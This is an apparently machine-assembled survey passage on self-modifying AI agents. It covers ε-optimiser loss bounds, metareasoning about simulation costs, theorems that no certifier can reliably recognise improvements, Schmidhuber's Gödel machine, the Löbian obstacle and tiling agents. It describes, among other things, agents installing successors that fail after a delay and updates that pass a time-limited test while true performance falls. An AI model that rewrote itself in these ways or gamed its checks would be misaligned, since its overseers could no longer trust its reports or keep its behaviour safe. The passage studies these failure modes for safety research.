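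The table gives the most each agent can lose from step *t* onwards when it can modify itself. The figures use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. For the impatient agent, the correct discount factor is 0.95, which raises the maximum total from 10 to 20.

| Agent | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.9 at step 51, 10 from step 67 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
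| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatient | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ^k = 1/2 | 8.5 |

For the ε-optimiser, the bound applies to the average loss over the percepts the agent might see. Only this loss grows with time. The other losses can be large, but they are the same at every step and no larger than for an agent that cannot modify itself.

The misaligned agent loses up to 2ε per step because it can undervalue a good option by ε and overvalue a worse one by the same amount. Suppose the right action gives a utility of 1 and the wrong one gives 0.98. If the agent believes that both give 0.99, it may choose the wrong one every time. Random errors of this size can also cause a serious loss. Tětek and colleagues show that, in the same kind of environment, the average loss from random errors can be a quarter as large as in the worst case.

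False beliefs do more damage because the errors accumulate over a sequence of percepts. An agent whose probabilities are off by 0.01 at each step can be off by 0.63 in the probability it assigns to what happens over 100 steps.

Self-modification does not increase any of these losses, because the agents optimise perfectly by slightly wrong standards. Theorem 16 applies to them with their own utility function, belief and discount factor in place of the correct ones, so every successor is as good as the original by those standards and inherits the same error.

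An ε-optimiser has no such protection, because even a very large loss counts for little if it is far enough away. Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each installing the next, that comes close to their bound. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies act perfectly and the rest act as badly as possible. Discounted to step one, the loss is less than 0.01, so the agent may adopt the first policy, but from step 67 onwards it gets nothing out of a possible 10.

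The loss can also come much sooner if it depends on an unlikely event. In a variant of another of their examples, the same agent could install a successor that behaves perfectly unless it sees a percept that has probability 0.001, in which case it gets nothing from step two onwards. The expected loss at step one is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, again within the agent's tolerance.

This kind of decline does not require self-modification. A fixed policy that acted well for 66 steps and badly afterwards would lose the same amount. Tětek and colleagues compare their agent with a fixed one that stays within ε of the best value at every history, not just at the start. Self-modification is dangerous because an agent can begin with a mechanism that keeps its errors small at every step, such as a good search procedure, and then replace it while the consequences still look negligible.

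How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about step 67, the loss is less than 0.01 and there is no problem. But designers often use discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they still want the agent to work well later. For them the result is a serious warning, and a lower discount factor makes the decline faster. However, this is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical ε-optimiser would deteriorate this way. They suggest studying agents whose errors are random and usually small.

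They also ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

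## Choosing how to simulate a successor

The theorems on self-modification assume that the agent can predict each successor's behaviour without using any resources. A physical agent would have to compute its predictions, perhaps by running the candidate program in a simulated world before installing it. It would need to decide how long to run the simulation, how precise to make it, and which world model to use. These decisions take time and energy, and they affect which successor the agent installs. Under the condition of full scope, uniform policy evaluation therefore covers them too.

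### One successor and two simulations

Suppose a candidate successor is equally likely to be good, worth 4 units of utility, or bad, worth −6. Installing it untested has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Keeping the current program is worth 0, so without more information the agent does not install the successor.

A perfect simulation subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff and always reveals whether the successor is good or bad. The agent then installs only a good successor, for an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. A rough simulation subtracts 0.2 and is correct 80% of the time, for good and bad successors alike. The successor is good and passes with probability 0.4, and is bad and passes with probability 0.1. Installing it only if it passes therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 = 0.8.

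| Simulation | Cost | Accuracy | Accuracy per unit of cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Rough | 0.2 | 80% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ranks everything by expected utility picks the perfect simulation. If it instead uses expected utility only to decide whether to install a successor, and ranks simulations by accuracy per unit of resources used, it picks the rough one and loses 0.2 in expected utility.

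The loss can be much larger, because accuracy per unit of cost does not depend on the size of the utilities. If both utilities were ten times as large, the perfect simulation would be worth 19 and the rough one 9.8. If they were half as large, the rough simulation would be better, at 0.3 against 0. The ratio is higher for the rough simulation in all these cases. It is higher still for a coin toss, which gives no information about the successor but is right half the time, so that at a cost of 0.01 its ratio is 50.

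The agent may also be able to combine simulations. If it can repeat the rough simulation and the errors are independent, it could keep going until one verdict leads the other by two. This takes about 2.9 runs on average, at a cost of 0.59, and gives the right answer 94% of the time. Its value is about 1.12, which is higher than that of the perfect simulation, the best option when the agent runs only one. But if the errors come from a wrong model of the world, every run will repeat them, and the extra runs will add cost without making the verdict more accurate.

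### The value of a computation

The idea of counting the resources used in thinking against an agent's utility is much older than the work on self-modification. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971. Type I, the ordinary kind, ignores those resources, while Good defined type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." One of his applications was chess, where a program decides which lines of play to examine before it moves. As Russell and Subramanian read him, a type II program with a time limit examines the lines that lead it to the best move it can find in that time.

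*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives the same idea as a formula. The agent picks the computation *c* that maximises

max over actions *a* of E_c[ u | a ] − cost(c)

where E_c uses the probabilities that the agent has after the computation. The agent doesn't know the result in advance, so it has to average this quantity over the possible results. That is how the simulations above got their values of 0.8 and 1.

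Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a method for controlling a program's reasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus what the agent loses by computing. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of a chapter from their book, lists two cases in which computing is pointless: the agent would lose more than it gains, or the result cannot change its choice.

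Both can happen with a promising successor. Suppose the successor is 95% likely to be good, so that installing it untested is worth 3.5. Even if it fails the rough simulation, it is still 83% likely to be good, and the agent should install it. The rough simulation therefore has no value, because its result can't change the agent's choice. The perfect simulation could change the choice, but using it is worth 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8, which is less than the 3.5 from installing the successor untested.

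Liu reports that Russell and Wefald assume the agent knows the outcome of each external action and is unsure only of its utility. This is a reasonable description of installing a program whose worth is unknown. They also value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards, a simplification that is harder to defend here. Suppose the successor has failed one rough simulation, so its chance of being good is down to 20%. A second run could at best bring this back to 50%, and the agent would still decline to install it. Judged alone, the second run has a value of −0.2. But it might lead to a third run that does change the decision, and if the agent can keep going, continuing is worth about 0.16.

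An agent can avoid this mistake by evaluating whole sequences of computations, but there may be a huge number of them. Russell and Subramanian warn that choosing the best computations is often harder than making the original decision. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, have still proved useful.

### Paying for the choice of method

If choosing a simulation also takes effort, the agent should presumably charge for that too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) writes the problem in terms of policies. Subtract from the utility U(π) of a policy the cost C(π) of evaluating it, to get a new utility

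U′(π) = U(π) − C(π)

The agent now has to evaluate U′, and doing so has its own cost, C′(π). Subtracting that cost creates another quantity to evaluate, and so on without end. The paper treats this regress as an objection to reasoning about costs as an account of limited agents.

In the successor example, suppose the agent has to spend 0.3 to work out which of the two simulations is better. It then ends up with 0.7, whereas running the rough simulation without comparing them would have given it 0.8. It should have skipped the comparison, but it would have needed another comparison to discover this.

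Russell and Subramanian propose comparing programs instead of individual deliberations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Such a program might follow a fixed rule, like always using the perfect simulation, without computing which method to use. They argue that only this comparison can justify imperfect deliberation, because within a single decision the agent could always have run a better sequence of computations.

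An agent that always uses the same simulation violates full scope, because it never compares that simulation with others. But its designers may have made the comparison when they chose the rule, using the same utility function that the agent uses for everything else. A self-modifying agent could also make the comparison itself and install the resulting rule in its successor. If it expects ten decisions like the one above, giving up 0.3 once to switch from the rough simulation to the perfect one gains 10 × 0.2 = 2.

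Bounded optimality leaves open whether the agent's problem makes sense when its options include every method of deliberation. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proved that it does. He begins with the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked whether expected utility theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. Under the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π ought to compute it, even if this costs more than the prize.

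Lipman treats the unknown result of a calculation as an uncertain fact about the world. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a second payment, which is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They know this rule but not whether the number is prime, so the second payment is uncertain to them. They could do the calculation or look for a better algorithm in a book, but they may not know whether their calculator can handle the calculation or whether the book will help.

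Each way of reducing uncertainty therefore brings new uncertainty. Lipman arranges the options in levels. For the agent with the uncertain successor, level 0 contains installing and declining. Level 1 adds the simulations, and level 2 adds ways of checking whether the rough simulation is right 80% of the time. Lipman asks whether the levels ever stop growing. If they do, the construction has reached a fixed point, where the options would include every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty and the description of that uncertainty would cover all those options.

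In general, levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are not enough, even taken together, because they leave out a procedure that tests the successor, then checks the simulation, then checks that check, and continues without end. This procedure uses computations from every finite level, so it belongs to none of them. Lipman adds it at a level above all the finite ones, with whatever uncertainty it brings, and keeps adding levels from there. Mathematicians number such levels with infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers.

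He then proves that some level is high enough by comparing the length of the hierarchy with the number of histories that one procedure can generate. Suppose each computation outputs a finite string of text and uses information from finitely many levels. A procedure then has at most countably many histories (no more than there are whole numbers), so it uses only countably many levels. If the hierarchy extends to the first uncountable ordinal, any countable collection of levels below that ordinal also lies below some earlier level. Every procedure has therefore already appeared at an earlier level. The finite levels are enough for a machine with finitely many possible outputs and a limit on its number of steps, provided there is also a finite limit on how many levels one computation can use.

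The result needs few assumptions. There must be some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can reveal. Without this limit, there would always be more computations than the description of the uncertainty could cover, for much the same reason that there are more policies than names. Adding a new option must also leave the agent's view of the earlier options unchanged. Lipman considers this natural because the theorist adds the levels while constructing the model, and the agent never has to think through them.

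Lipman assumes that the agent, at the fixed point, chooses whichever option it perceives as best. This is close to uniform policy evaluation with full scope. His theorem provides a well-defined set of options to rank, but it does not help the agent rank them well, because the agent's perceptions are its impressions before any computation and may be badly wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes coin tosses are reliable tests would still satisfy the model. His proof also gives no method for constructing the options or the perceptions, and he notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. Comparing actual programs is more practical for someone building an agent.

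### Successors that resist simulation

Some successors are hard to simulate because they are smarter than the agent. The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that an agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter agent will do. A chess player who could work out every move of a stronger opponent during a game could make those moves too, and would be just as strong. Even without knowing the moves, the weaker player can still predict that the stronger one will win.

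The argument applies only to predictions made as fast as the successor acts. If a successor is better only because it runs a thousand times as fast, the agent can simulate one day of its behaviour in a thousand days, or check a small sample of its decisions. Such tests may not be worth running, and a sample can miss a rare but serious fault. If the successor is much smarter, the agent will need general reasons to expect good results without knowing which actions will lead to them. Researchers call the study of this problem Vingean reflection. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other work on how an agent can reason about its successors without contradicting itself or becoming too conservative. The agent could prove things about the successor's program, although Löb's theorem limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability.

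Even with unlimited computing power, an agent might not be able to predict itself. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, points out that AIXI never has to ration its thinking or use a calculator. But if AIXI tried to predict its own actions, it would be looking for a computable pattern in behaviour that isn't computable. According to Wyeth, it would then have no guarantee of ever learning to predict the future.

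Doubt about its later self can lead an agent to a worse choice even when the doubt is unfounded. In an example Wyeth discusses, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but it isn't certain that it would choose to swim once in the water. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1 and drowning is worth −10. The agent will jump in only if it is more than about 91% confident that it will swim. Otherwise it stays on shore and never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

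Another problem arises if the successor simulates the agent. Suppose the successor will work alongside a copy of the old program and decides what to do by predicting that copy. The agent simulates the successor, which simulates the agent, and so on, and no simulation can finish until the one inside it does. A time limit stops the process, but the agent learns only that its simulation did not finish. The two programs can avoid the endless loop if they sometimes answer without simulating anything. If each does this with probability 0.1 whenever it runs, the chain ends after 10 levels on average, though the innermost answer is a guess.

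### What no certifier can guarantee

Moser and colleagues ask whether an automated test could reliably identify improvements. Their certifier is a program that takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, always finishes, and either approves or rejects *q*. In their simplest case, a program's true score J is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A certifier is sound if it approves only candidates that score higher than the current program, and complete if it approves every such candidate.

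Their Theorem 1 states that no certifier is both sound and complete. The proof, a diagonal argument, takes a current program that outputs 0 and constructs a candidate that runs the certifier on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the certifier approves the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the certifier has approved a program that is no improvement. If the certifier rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the certifier has missed an improvement.

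The theorem assumes that the candidate can run the certifier and can run for any length of time, and that the certifier must be right about every possible pair of programs. The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, provided that some program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953, which implies that no program can decide every question of this kind. Even a candidate that involves no trickery can be hard to judge. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and output 1 if it finds such a number. Correctly certifying this program as an improvement or rejecting it would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since the eighteenth century.

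Scores that depend only on outputs don't account for the time a program takes. Suppose instead that the value of an answer is multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The same proof still works, because a late answer is worth something. But the candidate has to run the certifier before it answers. If the certifier takes 100 steps, the missed improvement is worth less than 0.00003, which is too little to matter much to an agent that discounts delay this steeply.

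Moser and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no searcher can reliably find even a single improvement for every generator of candidates, let alone judge every candidate. The searcher receives the current program and the generator's code. It must always finish, and it may return only a proposal from the generator's list. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one, and it must never return anything else as an improvement. The proof constructs a list that starts with one special candidate and otherwise repeats the current program. The special candidate runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks it, and 1 otherwise. The searcher therefore fails either way, because the special candidate is not an improvement if picked and is the only improvement on the list if not.

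Moser and colleagues prove that even a randomized certifier cannot be right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If one could, a deterministic program could follow every possible sequence of the certifier's coin flips, calculate the certifier's probability of approving, and approve when that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the certifier's code makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

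These results still allow the rough simulation that was right 80% of the time. That figure is an average over the successors the agent expects to meet, so the simulation may be wrong every time about certain programs. Although it is neither sound nor complete, it was still worth 0.8. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that covers every program, and an agent that maximises expected utility just needs tests that are good enough on average.

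Theorem 3 shows how to recover a guarantee by setting limits. The searcher considers only the first *B* proposals, allows T_E steps to generate each one, and runs each candidate for at most *T* steps. It scores a candidate 1 only if the candidate outputs 1 within that time. The searcher can then try every proposal and always finish, and any program it returns is an improvement by the time-limited score. If all *B* proposals are generated in time and at least one is such an improvement, the searcher will return one. With 100 proposals, 10,000 steps to generate each and a million steps to test each, the search takes at most about 102 million simulated steps, including a test of the current program.

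The limits also make the special candidate fail. To judge it, the searcher has to run it, but the candidate runs the searcher in turn, so each has to wait for the other to finish. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The theorem doesn't specify how large the limits should be. A larger *T* lets the searcher recognize more candidates that succeed slowly, but it takes more computation, which is the same tradeoff as between a rough and a perfect simulation.

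A time limit can also lead to a steady decline over repeated updates. In an example from Moser and colleagues, with numbers added for illustration, a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its true score is 10 and its tested score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and makes it fail another that it used to solve. After five updates, the tested score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Every update passed the test, although no program was designed to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss. But if the agent needs its answers within the original limit, the updates were improvements.

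A designer can also give up either soundness or completeness. A certifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that approves everything is complete. A more useful certifier approves a candidate only when given a proof that the candidate is better than the current program. Moser and colleagues give the Gödel machine, which also counts its search time against its utility, as the standard example. If the proof system is sound, such a certifier never approves a non-improvement, but it cannot be complete. Proving that a candidate scores higher also requires proving that the current program scores 0, which may require showing that the current program never stops. No sound proof system can do this for every program that runs forever. Moser and colleagues conclude that any certifier of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

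## The Gödel machine: one proof test for every rewrite

The Gödel machine requires a proof before it changes any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber prefers proof to testing because measuring how much reward a program earns over a lifetime takes the whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one program this way. It can often check a proof about a program quickly.

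### The machine before its first rewrite

The machine's state s(t) is a bit string containing its entire memory at step *t*, and Env(t) is the state of its environment. A fixed function, which represents the hardware, computes the next state from these two. The memory includes a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the program *p*.

At step 1, the program has two parts that share the processor. One is a problem solver, which acts in the world and could be any existing reinforcement learning program. The other is the proof searcher. The machine's utility function is usually the reward it expects from now until its last step, N:

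u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(N) ]

The lifetime N may be unknown and can depend on the machine's actions, so the machine can gain by extending it. The utility function does not discount future rewards, but time still matters because the lifetime is finite and searching for proofs leaves fewer steps for earning rewards. Designers can also use a different utility function, such as worst-case reward.

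The proof searcher reasons from six groups of axioms:

| Axioms | What they describe | An example from Schmidhuber, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How memory changes at each step | The instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Reward | What instructions cost and which inputs count as reward | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How the world may respond to outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
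| Uncertainty | Probability theory, arithmetic and operations on strings | A certain input will arrive within 15,597 steps with probability above 0.998 |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including the program | Bits 7 to 9 of memory are 010 |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | The formula above |

The program therefore contains a full description of itself. This is not circular, because a program can be written to print its own code.

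The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs called proof techniques. A technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording an observation, so a proof never contains an invalid step. To record an observation, the technique reads part of the memory and adds its contents as a timestamped theorem. The machine can therefore use its inputs in proofs. It can also find out what a program outputs by running it, which is sometimes the fastest way.

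The searcher gives each technique a probability P, higher for shorter techniques, and works in phases. In phase *i* it runs every technique with P of at least 2^(−i) for 2^i × P steps. A technique with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best technique would take alone. The constant is roughly 1/P. If techniques use ten possible instructions, one that is eight instructions long has a probability of 10^(−8), so the search may take around 100 million times as long as running that technique directly. The machine can reduce this delay only by rewriting the searcher.

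### The target theorem and the switch

Besides a proof, a technique can write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. This is a program that will overwrite *p* if the machine ever runs it. A single bit in memory, the switchbit, records the decision, and starts at 0. The machine runs the candidate only after it has proved a target theorem, which has the form

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

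The left side is the utility of running the candidate at time t₁. The right side is the utility of keeping the current program, which continues to act in the world and search for other rewrites.

The time t₁ must be in the future because checking the proof takes time. Suppose a technique completes its proof at step 5,000,000 and has set t₁ to 5,010,000. An instruction named *check* then tests whether the last line of the proof has the required form and whether enough time remains. If so, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to the candidate. If not, the old program keeps running. The candidate can overwrite everything except memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input, so it can also replace the proof searcher and *check*.

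### Doubling the speed of the proof searcher

Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite with an easy proof is one that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine only needs to show which side of the target theorem is larger, without calculating either. He argues that this may be easy if the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life.

Suppose the machine has a billion steps left and divides them equally between the problem solver and the searcher. The problem solver earns 1 unit of reward for every 1,000 steps it runs. The searcher spends almost all its time in one subroutine, and a technique finds a version that gives the same results in half the time. Installing the new version takes 10,000 steps.

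The machine can use the saved time in two ways. The first is to keep the search at its old pace and give the problem solver the 250 million steps this frees, which earns an extra reward of 250,000. Installing the new program uses time worth at most 10 in reward. If the new program also makes the same later rewrites at the same times as the old one would, and these are worth as much as before, they add equally to both sides of the target theorem, so the proof doesn't have to establish whether they are good.

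Alternatively, the machine can leave the shares as they are and search twice as fast. The problem solver gets no extra reward for now, and the gain comes entirely from making later rewrites sooner. That helps only if those rewrites are improvements, since making a harmful one sooner would be a loss. The machine therefore has to prove something about the quality of its own future proofs, which is much harder than counting steps.

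### One utility function for every level

The same inequality covers every kind of rewrite. Schmidhuber lists changes to how the machine divides its time between acting and searching, to its problem solver, and to its axioms, where it might add theorems it has already derived. The machine might also build better hardware. If it expects to live 100 years and spends the first 10 building a faster computer, receiving no reward during that time, the computer is worthwhile only if it raises the machine's yearly reward by more than about 11%. The machine might delete its proof searcher in a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible.

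Even a rewrite that changes the utility function must pass the test under the old one, so the machine's evaluation matches the realistic value function, one of the three described above. Installing a utility function that assigns a million units to every step does not help a candidate pass, because the target theorem includes only the real rewards the new program would collect.

In most learning systems that improve themselves, a fixed method adjusts the part that acts. Designers could add a second method to adjust the first, and a third to adjust the second, but the top level would always stay fixed. The Gödel machine doesn't need this hierarchy, because the value of a rewrite includes everything that follows from it. For example, a change to the searcher might lose 10 units of reward now but lead to a better problem solver worth 30. The target theorem compares the net gain of 20 with the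 value of waiting, so changes to the searcher need no separate rule. Schmidhuber writes that all possible meta-levels are "collapsed into one", since proving that a rewrite is useful also proves that it is good for the later rewrites it affects.

The Gödel machine is a particularly strong case of uniform policy evaluation. It uses one utility function, which counts both rewards and the time spent on proofs, to evaluate changes to its actions, successors and methods of deliberation. But it doesn't fully meet the definition of uniform evaluation, which requires an agent to pick the best of all its options. The machine keeps its current program unless it finds a proof that another is better, so it may never rank most of the alternatives.

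### What "globally optimal" means

Theorem 4.1 of Schmidhuber's paper states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite made after proving a target theorem is globally optimal. He means that making the rewrite now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

In the proof, the machine chooses between running the candidate and continuing to search. The value of continuing already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the machine could not prove that switching now has the higher utility.

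The rule is therefore not greedy. Suppose the machine would earn 50 units without any rewrite, and a candidate rewrite would raise this to 60. If the searcher is about to find another program worth 80, continuing to search is worth nearly 80, and a machine with true axioms can't prove that it should adopt the first candidate.

"Globally optimal" is nevertheless a weaker claim than it seems, because the optimality is relative to the initial searcher, as Schmidhuber says. Suppose there is a program worth 100, but the searcher would take so long to find it that waiting is worth only 50. The machine can then install a program worth 60, and this choice is optimal under Theorem 4.1. A searcher that tried techniques in a different order might have found the better program in time. The perfect agent of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, compares its choice with every policy that has a name.

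The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. If the machine's axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem, it never rewrites anything, and the theorem holds trivially. Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption for the proof, because consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose one axiom says that a lever yields 3 units per press when it actually yields nothing. The machine might then prove that it should delete everything else and press the lever forever. That rewrite would be disastrous even though the machine's reasoning was valid, so the proof has to assume that every target theorem the machine proves is true.

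If the machine instead presses the lever before it finds this proof, it may record an observation that contradicts the axiom. In ordinary logic, a contradiction proves every statement, including the target theorem for any candidate. Schmidhuber suggests that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these conflicts. An axiom that gives a reward 99% probability does not contradict a press that earns nothing, although a wrong probability can still lead to a bad rewrite.

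### What the designers settle in advance

Schmidhuber claims that the machine contains no unmodifiable software. A rewrite of the program cannot change the hardware, the clock or the input, but it can change everything else. The designers choose the initial utility function, axioms, form of the target theorem, search order and division of time.

Until the machine first rewrites its searcher, these choices work like a separate evaluator in one respect, because they order the search by the length of techniques and not by their expected usefulness. A long technique that would save half the machine's lifetime is tried only after a great many short ones that achieve nothing. The initial machine lacks full scope, in the sense used earlier, because a fixed rule determines how it deliberates. That rule lasts only until the machine can prove that a different one is better.

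The proof test is harder to classify. It is a meta-level evaluator because it judges successors and not actions, but it isn't outside the objective because its criterion is the agent's own utility function. Still, requiring a proof is stricter than maximising expected utility. Suppose a million trial runs suggest that a new subroutine is always faster, but the machine cannot prove it. An agent that maximised expected utility would probably install the subroutine, but the Gödel machine would not unless its axioms allowed it to draw conclusions about the subroutine from trial runs.

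Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm does rely on this kind of evidence. It undoes past self-modifications unless the learner has earned reward faster since making them. He regards it as much weaker in theory because it does not necessarily favour changes that are provably best, but he reports that learners using it solved a complex task. A Gödel machine could switch to such a method, but it would first have to prove that the switch was better.

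### The Löbian obstacle

The main objection concerns rewrites whose value depends on later proofs. It rests on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent formal theory able to express arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this to individual statements. Let T be a theory and φ a statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. T can therefore prove that a proof of φ in T would make φ true only if it can prove φ itself.

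This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since T contradicts the assumption that φ is false, T proves φ.

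Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply this to an agent much like the Gödel machine. The agent has a fallback action whose effects it considers acceptable. A component that it doesn't fully trust may suggest another action, along with a proof in T that this action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't. Rewriting itself is one of the agent's possible actions.

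Suppose the agent considers installing a successor of the same design, which also uses T. It might try to justify this as follows:

1. The successor's own fallback will do at least as well as the agent's current fallback.
2. The successor will depart from its fallback only with a proof in T that the new action is at least as good.
3. Whatever T proves about these actions is true.
4. The successor will therefore do at least as well as the current fallback, and installing it is safe.

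The agent can establish the first two steps from the environment and the successor's code. By Löb's theorem, however, T can prove the third step for every action only if T already proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

Suppose the delivery robot's successor could drive down a flight of stairs, and T proves that this would be worse than staying put. Before approving the successor, the robot has to rule out that the successor will ever find a proof in T of the opposite. But T can prove both only if it is inconsistent, so ruling this out would amount to proving that T is consistent.

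The designers can believe that the theorems of T are true without proving it in T, so they can approve the original agent by the same argument that the agent cannot use for its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the agent's problem in a 2013 draft, and researchers now call it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle disappears if the agent can work out exactly what the successor will do after each observation, because it can then prove directly that each action is good without trusting the successor's proofs. The obstacle is serious in Vingean reflection, where the successor is too capable for the agent to predict. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper on this case by Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked at MIRI.

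### What this means for the Gödel machine

The Löbian obstacle does not contradict Theorem 4.1, because the theorem covers rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. The obstacle limits which rewrites the machine can prove useful. Schmidhuber answers a question about destructive later changes by saying that the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all future changes. This protection is sound, but it requires the kind of proof that Löb's theorem makes difficult.

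In the faster-searcher example, the machine may still be able to approve the version that gives the saved time to the problem solver, if the later rewrites cancel out. The version that searches twice as fast is much harder to approve, because the machine would have to show that whatever the searcher approves will be an improvement.

Fallenstein and Soares find another problem with the strict inequality in the target theorem. For a Gödel machine, the fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine with the same theory, which the machine cannot prove consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the continuing machine could approve any program, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so they conclude that it will not be able to prove that any action is strictly better than the fallback.

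This conclusion looks too broad when delay loses reward. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. Suppose the axioms state that no step can earn more than 1, that pressing the lever always earns 1, and that continuing to search would miss at least one press. A candidate that presses at every step from t₁ onwards then earns strictly more than any continuation of the search, even one that found the best program by luck. The machine can prove this without assuming that its theory is sound, because the limit applies to everything it might do. Such proofs are harder to find when the highest achievable reward is unknown, which is the usual reason to keep searching.

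### Weaker, stronger and endless theories

An agent can trust its successor's proofs if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. Fallenstein and Soares take this method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and point out that an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself in this way only seven times.

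Starting at a higher level delays the end but does not prevent it. An agent could begin with a theory that combines all the Tₙ and choose any finite level for its first successor, but each rewrite after that would use up one level. The same holds for any infinite ordinal, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

Another option is to have a separate program with a stronger theory approve the rewrites. The agent and all its successors use T₀, while this certifier uses T₁, which includes the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. The certifier can therefore approve the hundredth rewrite as easily as the first. But it can't approve a new certifier that also uses T₁, for the same reason as before, so the certifier has to stay as it is or become weaker. This makes it a permanent meta-level evaluator, separate from the agent it evaluates. It isn't outside the agent's objective,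 though, because it still judges successors by the agent's utility function.

An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors similar to itself, which can do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the trust this requires as a formal proof that a later agent's conclusions will be true. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can tile when their environment is a causal graph with a particular structure. A causal graph is a diagram of which events influence which others. The proof adapts an earlier one by Fallenstein and Soares, which covers environments about which the agent can prove some basic properties.

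The most promising construction that Fallenstein and Soares discuss is an endless sequence of theories, which Fallenstein found in 2013. Each theory proves only true statements, and each can prove that the next one is right about a limited class of statements. An agent can therefore keep rewriting itself indefinitely, with a new theory each time. The class contains statements that a computer could refute in finite time if they were false, such as "the robot never falls down the stairs", which a single fall would refute.

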